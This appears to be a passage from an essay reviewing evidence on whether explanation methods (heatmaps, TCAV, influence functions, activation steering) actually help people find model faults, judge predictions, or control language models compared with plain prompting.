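Samek and colleagues describe how heatmaps guided them in improving a model. They trained an image network to sort faces into eight age groups, from 0–2 to 60 and over, using 26,580 photographs. It chose the right group 56.5 per cent of the time and was at most one group out 90.0 per cent of the time.

The first heatmaps were hard to use. Occlusion marked the background as evidence against an age group, and the plain gradient and one version of relevance propagation produced a confusing mixture of positive and negative scores. A version of relevance propagation with different rules for different layers was much easier to read. It showed that baldness counted in favour of both the youngest and oldest groups, and that a broad smile counted against the oldest, probably because the training data contained few smiling old people.

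Samek and colleagues then added a training stage that used about 260,000 photographs of celebrities of known age. They assumed that older celebrities at public events would smile more often than the older people in the original collection. Accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent for the exact age group and 96.0 per cent for predictions within one group of it. In the new heatmaps, a smile no longer counted as evidence against being over 60, but glasses on men now counted as evidence of old age.

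The rise of 6.5 points is weak evidence that the heatmaps were useful. A developer who had never seen one might have added the celebrity photographs anyway, to give the network more faces to learn from. To separate the two effects, we could train another network on equally many extra photographs in which old people rarely smile. If its accuracy rose just as much, knowing about the smiles would not have contributed to the improvement. Samek and colleagues report no such comparison.

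The heatmaps gave the developers information that extra data could not, because accuracy figures don't show which features a network uses. Without heatmaps, the developers would have seen only the better results and had no reason to suspect the glasses. However, the published heatmaps of smiles cover only one woman and three pictures of the same man. A developer could test whether smiles lower the network's age estimates by adding smiles to 1,000 photographs of people over 60 and counting how many the network moved to a younger group. Repeating the count after retraining would show how much the problem had shrunk.

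Horse pictures from PASCAL VOC, a well-known image-recognition competition, are better evidence that heatmaps can reveal what other checks miss. The competition's best model recognized horses partly by a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of many horse pictures. According to Samek and colleagues, nobody had noticed this flaw in the data for almost ten years. The model did well on the competition's test because the test pictures had the tag too. Once heatmaps had revealed the tag, anyone could crop it out.

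Researchers made discoveries like this more or less by accident, while examining heatmaps that looked suspicious. Nobody can examine heatmaps for millions of pictures by hand, so Samek and colleagues recommend SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few of the model's typical strategies instead of every picture.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Cases where explanations helped people find a fault don't show how often people would miss one. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice a fault in 2016, using a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from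 12 to 25. However, the students saw the same pictures twice and there was no control group, so some might have thought of the snow on a second look even without the explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). A spurious correlation is a link in the training data that has nothing to do with the task, such as the one between the copyright tag and horses. They created such links in x-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs by adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to other pictures switched its prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

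The experimenters measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and two random images score close to 0. For hand x-rays with a tag, plain gradients scored 0.65 on the faulty model and 0.56 on the sound model, even though the sound model ignored the tag. For dogs, they scored higher on the sound model (0.76) than on the faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily blame a model that didn't use it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it.

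They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters warned some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others to find out for themselves. Some saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of a picture. Others saw TCAV's concept scores, the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation at all. These are the median ratings:

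| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV both lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they made people more hesitant about only the faulty model. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using it. The influential pictures made people equally hesitant about both models, so they didn't help people choose between them.

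*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different account of the failure. It measures how well a computer can tell the explanations of faulty models from those of sound ones. It finds that the explanations often contain substantial information about the fault, but in a form that people can't see. If so, a program that compares heatmaps might detect faults that a person looking at them would miss.

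The wolf experiment probably turned out better because snow is easy to see and filled the background of the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect that a model relies on a visible signal to compute heatmaps for pictures that contain the signal, and for the class associated with it. Heatmaps are therefore a reasonable way to check a suspected fault but a poor way to discover one, unless it is as conspicuous as snow or a copyright tag. Their experiments covered only images, and people may find it easier to notice a suspicious word than a blurred background.

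### Doctors with and without explanations

A doctor usually can't repair a model but has to decide in each case whether to believe its prediction. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a likely cause. Without a model, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

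Predictions from an ordinary model raised the participants' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heatmaps. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heatmaps therefore gave participants very little protection when they most needed it. The study used written cases and one style of explanation, so other explanations might do better with real patients.

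Orgad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. They also describe a system that combines GPT-4 with explicit rules to extract data from medical records, and whose transparency gave radiologists the confidence to use it. Their confidence is a weaker result than improved accuracy would be, since a radiologist can be confident in a wrong answer.

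Experts may gain more from a model that contains knowledge they lack. In another of Orgad and colleagues' examples, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters learnt ideas they could use in their own games, without having to decide whether to trust a particular move.

### Explanations against plain instructions

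Developers of language models can compare explanation-based methods with an obvious alternative, which is to tell the model what to do. Suppose that a developer wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. She can write this in the prompt, or she can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on suitable examples. If she has found a direction w in the model's internal activity that represents the bridge, she can also steer the model by changing its activity from h to

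h + αw

while it writes, where α sets the strength.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options for 500 concepts on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how relevant it was to the user's request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

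3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that does nothing but repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0 because it ignores the request.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection scores below are the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

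| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that adjusts internal activity) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of extra parameters) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
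| Dictionary feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger on the larger model. In the last two rows, which are the most informative about explanations, choosing a dictionary feature by how well it detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A direction can therefore detect a concept well without being a good way to make the model use it.

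Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary features performed poorly partly because their automatically generated labels were bad. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed its other checks. With these labels, steering with dictionary features came close to the LoRA score on several of the websites' topics, though prompting still did better. Incorrect labels therefore explain part of the original failure. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe such steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

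Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, got better results from steering by first studying how prompting works. They compared a model's internal activity with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activity strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every word. They then trained a steering method to imitate this uneven pattern. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. This is a good example of actionable work because a finding about the model's internal activity led to a specific method, which they tested against prompting.

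The advantage did not extend to every task. When the larger Gemma model had to follow instructions about the format of its answers, prompting succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for the best of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods. Combining prompting and steering raised the success rate to 93.1 per cent, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar limit in tests of personality, sentiment and language. Steering could match or beat prompting when the target was broad, but fell further behind as the target became more specific.

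The most thorough comparison so far also favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, fluency and relevance. No steering method beat prompting at including the target concept without also doing more damage overall. This also applies to Heyman and Vandeputte's method. Its higher scores came from a measure that covers only fluency and relevance, so it could not detect a loss of knowledge or mathematical ability. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering when a developer wants a very strong effect or needs to adjust its strength.

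All these experiments used small models from 2024 or earlier and tested a task that suits prompting, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They also gave every method its target in advance, but a developer who doesn't know that a model relies on copyright tags can't write a prompt telling it to stop.

Explanations may therefore be most useful for finding what to change. Orgad and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which Christopher Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. Influence functions estimate how each training example affects a model's behaviour. After removing the harmful demonstrations, Agia's team matched or beat the best existing results with 33 per cent of the original data. A prompt could not have identified those demonstrations, but a simpler way of filtering the data might have. A developer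 should try a simpler filter before running the influence calculations.
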